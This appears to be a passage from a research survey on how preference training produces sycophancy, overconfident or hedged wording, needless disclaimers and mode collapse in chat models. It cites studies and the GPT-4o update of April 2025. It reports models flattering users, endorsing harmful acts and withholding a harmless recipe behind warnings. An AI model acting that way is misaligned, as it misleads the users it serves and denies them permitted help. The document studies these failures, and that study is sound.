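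Predictions based on the average score can even get the direction of the change wrong. Suppose that correcting answers all score 0, nine in ten agreeing answers score −0.1, and the remaining one in ten scores 0.5, perhaps because it flatters the user unusually well. The agreeing answers then average −0.04, slightly worse than the corrections. With β = 1, agreement falls from 20% to 19.7%. With β = 0.1, the rare high scorers have a multiplier of about 148, and agreement rises to 79%. A developer who tested a lightly trained version of this model would see sycophancy fall, and might not expect it to rise with more training.

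Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but it depends only on how the answers rank, not on the size of the gaps between their scores. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement is N × Cov(A, U^(N−1)), where U is the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. If 20% of answers agree with the user and all of them outscore the corrections, even narrowly, best-of-4 returns an agreeing answer 59% of the time and best-of-16 does so 97% of the time.

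### From raters' choices to the gap in scores

Shapira and colleagues trace the scores back to the raters with what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. This is the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, taken over every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one. If raters favour agreement by 55 to 45 in every pairing, the statistic is 0.20. It leaves out comparisons between two agreeing answers because they don't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction.

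If the raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward model has learned their preferences perfectly, the statistic equals the mean reward gap. Weak optimisation then increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when this mean is positive.

Weak optimisation on ratings can reduce agreement even when raters prefer agreeing answers in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat any correction 60% of the time, while the remaining one in ten is so fawning that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons. But log-odds give lopsided results much more weight, so the average log-odds of an agreeing answer winning are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.89 = −0.02, and weak optimisation would slightly reduce agreement. A few raters' strong disgust can therefore outweigh a widespread mild preference for agreement, if it shows up as near-unanimous rejection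 of the worst flattery.

Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that the mean reward gap is still positive if the bias statistic is larger than ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often raters prefer one answer to the other, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the probabilities range from 10% to 90%, an average error of two percentage points requires a statistic above 0.22, and the 55-to-45 raters in the example would fall short. Agreement might still rise in that case, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

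The bias also favours whichever side of an argument the user takes. Raters may reward one answer for supporting a gun owner who opposes a new law and another for supporting a neighbour who wants it. A developer could therefore balance the political views in a dataset perfectly and still train a reward model to score agreement highly.

On this account, sycophancy starts with the raters and optimisation amplifies it. However, the theorem assumes a reward model that has learned from unlimited data, and real reward models sometimes give high scores to things that people dislike, such as the padding and vagueness in the previous section. A reward model could also learn to reward agreement from an accidental pattern in its data, and optimisation would amplify that just as readily.

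### Do real reward models score agreement higher?

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' collection. Each question came with a wrong suggestion or an objection from the user. For every prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. They compared the average scores the reward models gave the two groups.

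On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrections. The rate was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user only suggested an answer, and it was similar across question sets and reward models. The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, which helps explain why Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation only sometimes made sycophancy worse.

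Shapira and colleagues then tested whether these gaps predict how optimisation changes sycophancy. They split the prompts by which group of answers had scored higher, then ran best-of-N on an SFT model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. A version trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the SFT model.

The best-of-N result is not very surprising, since a reward model that scores agreement highly will select answers that agree. The experiment also shows that a reward gap measured on answers one model was instructed to write carries over to answers another model writes without those instructions. Neither experiment measured human raters' preferences. The theory links those preferences to the reward gap, but the study did not test whether the prompts with a large gap were the ones on which people preferred agreement.

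### Charging for agreement

The formula also suggests a remedy. If agreeing answers have gained an unfair advantage in the scores, the developer can subtract it. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement on a prompt:

penalty = β × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀

The developer subtracts this penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false claim. In the 55-to-45 example, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 7.4 = 0.20, which equals the score gap the raters created, so agreement stays at 20%. Of all the policies that don't raise agreement, this one is the closest to the ordinary RLHF result in KL divergence, so it preserves as much as possible of what else the model learned from the ratings.

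The penalty doesn't remove the 20% that was already there. It also requires the developer to know which of the user's claims are false and to detect when an answer endorses them. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average across many prompts. They did not train a model with either penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

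Detecting agreement may be the hardest part of reducing it. A model can endorse a claim by leaving out contrary evidence, and a detector for explicit agreement will miss this. Training against such a detector would favour the kinds of agreement it doesn't detect.

Another approach changes the reward model's input. A summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* describes a less sycophantic version of the reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic assistant from 2023. The researchers created it by adding a user request for the most truthful answer possible to the start of the conversation. This method doesn't require a list of false claims, but it can only help where the reward model can distinguish true answers from false ones.

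Shapira and colleagues also think their analysis supports replacing human ratings with written rules or supervision by other models. That would help only if the replacement were less biased, but the LLM judges in the previous section chose flattering answers more often than people did.

### When users rate the answers to their own questions

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters would reward agreement with a false claim. A rater may know that the claim is false and still prefer the answer that seems more supportive. Or the rater may believe the claim, in which case the sycophantic answer looks correct.

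If the second explanation accounts for much of the bias, who rates the answers should matter. A person who writes a prompt containing a mistake and then rates the answers will always share the mistake, while an independent rater might not. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but haven't tested, that training on people's ratings of answers to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent ratings.

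InstructGPT's contractors mostly rated answers to other people's prompts. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat application instead collect ratings from the person who asked, who may be upset, proud of a business plan, or in the middle of an argument with a spouse. If the conjecture is right, ratings from those buttons are especially risky training data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

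OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is consistent with that worry but doesn't confirm it. On Thursday 24 April 2025, the company began releasing an update to the model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, this behaviour had led OpenAI to change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

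OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". It promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The second, published on 2 May, described what had changed in training.

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which OpenAI says is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it probably made the shift towards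 sycophancy larger. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores corrections 0.3 higher than agreement, while user clicks score agreement 0.5 higher. If clicks make up 30% of the reward, the combined score favours corrections by 0.06. If they make up 45%, it favours agreement by 0.06. With β = 0.1 and a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time, agreement falls to 12% in the first case and rises to 31% in the second. This invented example shows how a signal can seem harmless in a mixture until another signal gets weaker.

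OpenAI's checks before the launch failed to catch the model's sycophancy. Its standard evaluations of behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet the launch process included no evaluation for it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

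The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI had just added to training. If users click thumbs-up when a model takes their side, a more sycophantic model will pass the test more easily. The testers' doubts were harder to quantify, but they didn't depend on those clicks.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and committing to block launches over a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Ryan Lowe, who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and had since left the company, saw a more basic problem. In a comment reprinted by *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he wrote that "including thumbs up data at all is risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

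The episode is the best-documented case of a widely used model becoming more sycophantic after a change in its reward. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs-up data in particular, because OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison between versions trained with and without that data.

### How people rate a model that takes their side

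The users in OpenAI's A/B test may have liked the update for many reasons. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues describe experiments that isolate one possible reason, which is that the model sides with the user in a personal conflict.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models all date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several versions of Llama. They found that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a figure Stanford University (2026) repeated in its announcement.

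That figure is a difference in percentage points. On about 3,000 questions asking for personal advice, the human answers endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The models endorsed it 87% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 77% to 94%, according to an appendix to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. The gap is therefore 48 points, and the models endorsed users' actions more than twice as often as people did.

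These percentages cover only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. Cheng and colleagues excluded the rest, which made up 69% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's, because human annotators couldn't reliably tell implicit approval from neutrality. As a share of all answers, explicit endorsement was 12% for people and 39% for GPT-5, while two small models endorsed users about as rarely as people did. Most of the models still endorsed users more than people did, but the difference is less dramatic.

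Cheng and colleagues also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had decided against the poster, so the human rate of siding with the poster was zero by design. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average. In a third set of prompts, users described harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed these acts 47% of the time on average. In the preprint, the rates ranged from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3, with Claude at 29% and GPT-5 at 57%. Models that have all had some form of post-training can evidently differ widely in how often they endorse such acts.

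Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to test how people respond. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict from the Reddit forum and read an answer that either took their side or said they were in the wrong. One of these experiments also varied whether the answer sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

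The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale (0 to 7 for trust).

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answers | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
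| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People trusted the sycophantic version more, thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. It also left them more sure of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship. The effects on their judgment were about the same whether the answer was warm or machine-like, so a developer can make an assistant friendly without making it sycophantic.

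Participants don't seem to have noticed the bias. When Cheng and colleagues asked for written impressions, 7% of those who had used the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who had used the other one, according to the preprint. This makes it harder to fix the ratings by telling raters to watch out for flattery, because they can't mark an answer down for a bias they mistake for fairness.

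The experiments have a serious limitation, however, because they compared the sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to consider the user's behaviour "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the real conflicts, nobody had established that the user was wrong. Some participants must have behaved reasonably and been told they hadn't, so they understandably trusted that chatbot less. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison, partly because people often took neutral answers as approval. The experiments show that people prefer a model that supports them to one that condemns them, but they didn't test how people would rate a model that disagreed only when the user's story gave it good reason to.

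Even so, participants gave higher ratings when they were told they were right, which is the direction Shapira and colleagues' theory requires. They were rating conversations about their own lives, much as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward agreement and would see satisfied users at every step.

### Sycophancy in late 2026

Some small open models remain highly sycophantic on standard tests. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 in November 2026. When a user argued against a correct answer about maths or medicine, the finished models switched to a wrong one in 43 to 68% of cases. On questions of politics, philosophy and language research, they sided with the user's stated opinion 92 to 94% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. These models have at most 8 billion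 parameters, so the rates may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial assistants.

Yang and colleagues don't think ratings are the main cause of sycophancy. On average, the models were about as sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, as they were at the end of training. Yao and colleagues found more mixed results in 13 versions of small open models, including Tülu 3. Base models already shifted their answers towards a claim in the prompt, but they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. After post-training, every model changed its answer in response to such objections more often than its base model had.

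In the formula, p can be high before training on ratings begins. If a reference model already sides with the user 90% of the time, preference training can add at most ten percentage points, even if the raters are strongly biased.

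## Do raters reward hedging or punish it?

Studies of preference data have repeatedly found that raters and reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Yet people who find chatbots too agreeable often complain that they also hedge, for example by surveying both sides when asked for an opinion or recommending a doctor when asked about a headache. Lambert and Calandra listed hedging among the behaviors that ChatGPT learned from a flawed reward model.

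The contradiction arises mostly because people use "hedging" to mean several different habits. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a cold. "I think so, but I'm not certain" contains weakeners, phrases that mark uncertainty. "People respond to medicines differently, and there are several factors to consider" is a non-committal answer. It may sound confident, but it doesn't answer the question. "Yes, but consult a doctor before taking any medication" answers the question and adds a safety disclaimer. Training can make one of these habits rarer and another more common. Most of the direct measurements are of weakeners.

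### Ratings count against "I think"

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023. Without special instructions, only 5% of the answers contained a phrase expressing confidence or doubt. When the prompts encouraged such phrases, most of the models used emphatic ones, such as "I'm certain", more often than ones expressing doubt. The answers worded with certainty were wrong 47% of the time.

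In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the SFT model used hedging phrases more often than emphatic ones, and the RLHF model did the opposite. LLaMA-2's chat models also reversed the pattern of their base models, although that comparison can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the reward favoured this change by giving an open reward model questions about capital cities, each with the opening of an answer. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82, and weakeners such as "I think it's" −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain openings and weakeners corresponds to a predicted 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain wording.

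The raters' own bias was far smaller. In four datasets used to train that reward model, weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore preferred plain statements to emphatic ones and liked weakeners least.

If weakeners occur independently in the two texts of a pair, those percentages mean a text with a weakener loses to one without about 53% of the time. With β = 0.1, perfect optimisation for this 53–47 preference would cut the share of answers containing weakeners from 20% to 7%. However, raters may have rejected some of these answers because they were wrong, not because of their wording, since writers who admit to being unsure are often wrong.

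An answer can sound certain without a phrase like "I'm certain." Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on each answer or look it up. People relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic openings, but chose to look up about 90% of the answers that began with a hedge. Training that only removes "I think" therefore makes answers sound more confident.

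Overconfidence also hurt participants' decisions after it stopped. In a separate game of 50 rounds, with feedback after each one, some participants used an assistant that was sometimes emphatic about wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. After its wording became reliable, they made the right decision only 86% of the time, while participants whose assistant had instead doubted some correct answers recovered to 98%.

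### Confident answers hide their mistakes

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a confident tone makes factual errors harder to notice. Raters might also dislike hedges simply because they make an answer less pleasant to read, but that would be a less serious problem.

The researchers instructed several models to answer either cautiously or authoritatively, and crowdworkers judged the answers without seeing the instruction. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. In ordinary answers, the crowdworkers reported factual errors at a rate 16 percentage points lower than the researchers did. The gap was 22 points for authoritative answers and 5 points for cautious ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious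 answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. On its own, this could simply mean that good answers tend to sound assured. The comparison of errors is stronger evidence because it shows that crowdworkers judged the facts differently depending on the tone. This effect also makes the bias hard to remove by telling raters to put accuracy first, since they may still judge the accuracy of a confident answer too generously.

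### High confidence scores for good and bad answers

Weakeners are an indirect sign of confidence, so Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used numbers instead. They took answers that people had already labelled as better or worse and added a line stating the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Reward models consistently gave the same answer a higher score with a stated confidence of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, for both the better and the worse answers.

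Language models trained on preferences also stated higher confidence than their SFT versions when asked to rate it as a number. The increase may be justified if the models also became more accurate. Leng and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results for Llama 3 8B are mixed. Calibration error was lower after PPO than after SFT in nine of twelve comparisons, and accuracy was higher in all nine.

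Leng and colleagues tested the reward model's influence more directly in a variant of the experiment. They added requests for a confidence score to some training prompts, so the ordinary reward model also scored the stated confidence. For Llama 3 8B, calibration error was higher than under ordinary PPO in nine of twelve comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that a reward model's bias toward confidence carries over to the language model, at least when the prompt asks for a numerical confidence score.

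One of their remedies retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the calculation:

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − average reward) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, and s is the stated confidence, rescaled from 0 to 1. Suppose the average reward is 1. A good answer with r = 2 receives a reward of 2.8 if the model states 90% confidence and 1.2 if it states 10%. A poor answer with r = 0 receives −0.8 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 10%. The model gains from stating high confidence only when the answer is better than average. Training with this reward lowered Llama 3 8B's calibration error on a test of everyday knowledge from 17.3 points under ordinary PPO to 4.6, with almost no change in accuracy.

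The method is limited by how accurately the reward model scores the answer itself. If a wrong answer is convincing enough to score above average, the formula rewards the language model for being confident about it.

### The penalty persists in newer reward models

Developers have trained newer reward models not to favour long answers, sometimes so strongly that long correct answers now lose to wrong ones more often than short correct answers do. But newer models are still biased against answers that express doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the reward model that Zhou and colleagues had used and four newer ones, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, then repeated the test with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer.

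Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The table shows the drop in accuracy for each reward model before and after a correction the researchers designed. A negative number means the hedge slightly improved accuracy.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged, in points | Loss after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (used by Zhou and colleagues) | 9.4 | −3.6 |
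| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The older model's accuracy on these questions was already close to chance, so it had less to lose, and its smaller loss isn't a sign of better judgment. The benchmark leader, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored a hedged correct answer above a plainly worded wrong one in only 26.5% of the maths questions.

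The correction works on the reward model's internal activations, the long list of numbers from which its last layer calculates the score. Fein and colleagues recorded these activations for answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" and for the same answers beginning "The answer is". They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. The difference, scaled to length one, is a direction p that represents hedging. For any new answer with activations h, they then remove the part that lies along that direction:

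h_corrected = h − (p · h) p

If p were the first of three numbers, the correction would turn (3, 4, 1) into (0, 4, 1). The last layer could no longer lower the score because of whatever the first number measured, but it would still receive the other two. The method needs only a modest set of paired examples and no retraining. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, stayed at 70.1%.

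The corrected reward model prefers hedged wording more often on questions it gets wrong than on questions it judges correctly, which is roughly what a developer would want. Before the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B almost always scored a correct answer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, higher when it was worded plainly than when it was hedged. Afterward, it did so 65% of the time on questions it judged correctly and 34% of the time on questions it got wrong. But the hedged wording still scored higher on about a third of the questions the reward model judged correctly, so a language model trained on these scores might learn to hedge unnecessarily, though Fein and colleagues did not train one to test this.

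The same technique worked poorly for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with a user's wrong suggestion without side effects, such as also reducing the reward for agreeing with a correct one. The penalty for "I'm not sure" seems to be simpler in these reward models, and therefore easier to remove.

Reward models do favour correct answers, but a confident tone can outweigh correctness. In Fein and colleagues' study, the four newer reward models preferred a correct maths solution to a wrong one 75 to 85% of the time when the two were of similar length. Some critics therefore overstate the case when they argue that RLHF doesn't reward truth at all. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), for example, describes it as "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient".

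DeVilling's point about wording holds up better. A model may assign a 70% probability to each of 50 answers and get exactly 35 right, so its internal estimates are perfectly calibrated. But if it writes "The answer is X" every time, the reader can't tell which answers to check.

Developers can also give an LLM judge a different standard. In a rubric from *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a project on generating preference data, the judge is instructed to assess whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. The rubric lists phrases such as "probably" as signs of uncertainty and treats their absence as a sign of confidence. Under this rubric, hedging a doubtful claim can raise the score, provided the judge can identify the claim as doubtful.

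### Where non-committal answers come from

None of this explains why an assistant would refuse to take a position. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the finished assistant by giving both 84 unfinished sentences. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" by predicting a disaster for the American people, and it wrote about abortion access as a right. The assistant described the Medicare proposal neutrally and summarised arguments on each side of the abortion debate.

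Tam then altered the models' activations while they generated text, pushing them towards Republican or Democratic rhetoric. The base model's political text became partisan in the chosen direction, while the assistant's remained balanced. The assistant's neutrality was therefore not just a chance result of the prompts, though Tam studied only one small model from 2024.

Tam also used the prompt "The best way to cook a steak is" as a non-political control. The base model recommended searing the steak and finishing it in the oven. The assistant said it was a matter of "personal preference" and began listing methods. Tam treats the two answers as similar cooking advice, but only the base model chose a method. A rule about political neutrality can't easily explain that difference, so the habit of listing options may have a more general cause, though one example isn't enough to establish what it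 is.

Tam's comparison also can't show whether ratings produced the change. Meta trained the assistant through several rounds of SFT, selection of high-scoring answers and DPO, and Tam compared only the beginning and the end. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' stances through each training stage. After SFT, the models' stances matched those in the example answers, and preference training on widely used datasets then changed them very little. Preference training could shift the stances substantially when the researchers built pairs of answers that expressed clearly different values. In ordinary pairs, both answers may take much the same stance, so the model learns little from them about which stance to take. If neutrality follows this pattern, assistants learn it mainly from example answers written in a balanced style.

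Many political tests of language models can't show whether raters reward or punish hedging, because they require a yes or a no. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on political questions and found mostly small or moderate shifts in bias, with a few reversals. Some base models didn't give a usable yes or no until the prompt included examples. Tam points out that a forced choice prevents a model from giving arguments on both sides. A model could therefore become much more non-committal in conversation while its answers on such a test barely changed.

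### Do people like balanced answers?

Ratings might still favour balance on contested topics. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 people in the United States rate answers to questions about 20 divisive policies, such as gun control and school vouchers. Some answers argued for one side, while balanced answers gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

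| Type of answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary answers from five leading models | 0.59 to 0.64 | 0.61 to 0.72 |

People approved of a balanced answer nearly as much as one that took their side, and far more than one that took the other side. If raters were split evenly between the two sides, the balanced answer would average about 0.69 and either one-sided answer 0.61, so a divided group of raters can reward compromise. But individual users would, on average, give the highest rating to an answer that agreed with their politics. The same preferences can therefore favour neutrality when the model doesn't know the user's view and sycophancy when it does.

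Some people objected strongly to balanced answers, though the averages don't show it. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. People who disliked balanced answers complained of false balance more often than people who disliked the models' ordinary answers did. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". Another participant praised an answer from Grok, xAI's model, for stating its view immediately.

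Stray and colleagues measured approval but did not train a model on it. Their results show that raters could reward balance, but not that ratings have made assistants balanced. They also chose disputes about values, so their results don't suggest that people want a survey of opinions when they ask which of two laptops to buy.

Written policy is a better-documented source of neutrality. Stray and colleagues note that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and that AI companies have tuned their models against neutrality tests. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic use proprietary tests, and the details of their methods are unclear. A company that wants balance can include balanced answers in the SFT examples or instruct a judge to favor them, whatever raters think of them.

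Bharadwaj and colleagues suggested that raters favor vague answers because they are hard to prove false. For everyday questions, this is the most plausible link between ratings and hedging, but none of these studies traced a preference for vagueness from raters' labels to a language model that had stopped making recommendations.

### Safety disclaimers

A model can sound confident and still add disclaimers. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Yet when they asked it how to make sloe gin, a liqueur, it gave no recipe and warned that home production might be illegal and that some recipes might contain toxic ingredients. Command 52B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on preference scores without RLHF, gave a recipe straight away. Even when instructed to be authoritative, Llama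 recommended consulting a medical professional before drinking alcohol, and then began to list the ingredients.

Raters who care only about helpfulness probably wouldn't teach a model to withhold the recipe. In the same study, Hosking and colleagues estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's overall rating more than any other kind of fault they examined, and much more than factual errors did.

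Harmlessness ratings create a different incentive. When a rater chooses the safer of two answers about alcohol or medicine, a warning can help an answer win and will rarely make it lose. If a developer adds that score to a helpfulness score, the model could learn to answer confidently and attach a disclaimer, or to give only the disclaimer if harmlessness has enough weight. This is a plausible explanation of the sloe gin answer, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because Llama and Command differed in much more than their ratings.

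Models' choices among questions fit the same explanation. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) ranked types of question by how readily 20 models chose to answer them. The models avoided questions with a high risk of harm and favoured those where they could be most helpful. All 20 also strongly avoided requests for ethical judgments and product recommendations. A wrong product recommendation is seldom dangerous, so avoiding harm can't be the only reason. Both kinds of request call for the model to commit to an answer that someone may dispute.

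These choices are about which questions a model answers, and they don't show which stage of training produced the pattern. To test this directly, researchers could train copies of one model on the same helpfulness ratings, add harmlessness ratings for only some of them, and count the disclaimers in each copy's answers to harmless questions.

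## Why do models settle on the typical answer when many would do?

Many requests have no single best answer. Hundreds of replies would satisfy someone who wants a joke about coffee or a name for a cat, yet a chat model often gives almost the same one every time. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They also cite a set of stories by GPT-4, 59% of which began with "Once upon a time".

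Researchers call this narrowing "diversity collapse" or "mode collapse" (the mode is the most probable value in a distribution). "Typical" here means probable as a reply to a particular request. Valparaíso may be a typical answer to a request for a random city, even though most people wouldn't name it first.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model can be either less or more varied than the text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the dataset. There are two main explanations for the loss of variety, and both can be true. Raters may prefer familiar text, which biases the data. The training objective may also be best satisfied by a narrow range of outputs, so that even unbiased ratings would produce a narrow model.

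### A preference for familiar text

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they tend to choose the more familiar and predictable of two equally good answers. This fits old findings in psychology that people come to like things they have seen often (the mere-exposure effect) and tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

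To work out what this does to a model, they split the reward into two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The first part is the answer's real quality. The second is its typicality, measured by the probability the base model assigns it, since a base model has learned to predict ordinary text. The weight α is how much raters reward typicality, and α = 0 means they don't reward it.

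The solution formula from the first section multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). With this reward, the multiplier contains the factor exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the π_ref that was already there gives

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels. Their new probabilities are then the old ones raised to the power γ and rescaled to add up to one. When α is positive, γ is above 1, so probability shifts from the less likely answers to the more likely ones.

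Suppose a base model knows three equally good jokes about coffee and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time:

| | Most typical joke | Second joke | Third joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (no typicality bias) | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| γ = 2 (α equal to β) | 66% | 24% | 11% |
| γ = 5 (α four times β) | 92% | 7% | 1% |

With γ = 5, a user would have to ask about a hundred times to hear the third joke once, although nobody thinks it is worse than the others.

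The bias matters most when answers are close in quality. With β = 0.1, the third joke would need a quality advantage of 0.18 to become as likely as the first at γ = 2, and of 0.46 at γ = 5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, raters without typicality bias would prefer a joke with those advantages about 55% and 61% of the time. In maths, a wrong answer is much worse than a right one, so quality easily outweighs typicality. Jokes, names and opening lines are often close in quality.

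### Do raters really reward typicality?

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer's correctness separately from its overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair had the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and checked whether raters had found the more typical answer more helpful. They measured typicality with two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

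The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the one it was paired with won about 59% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

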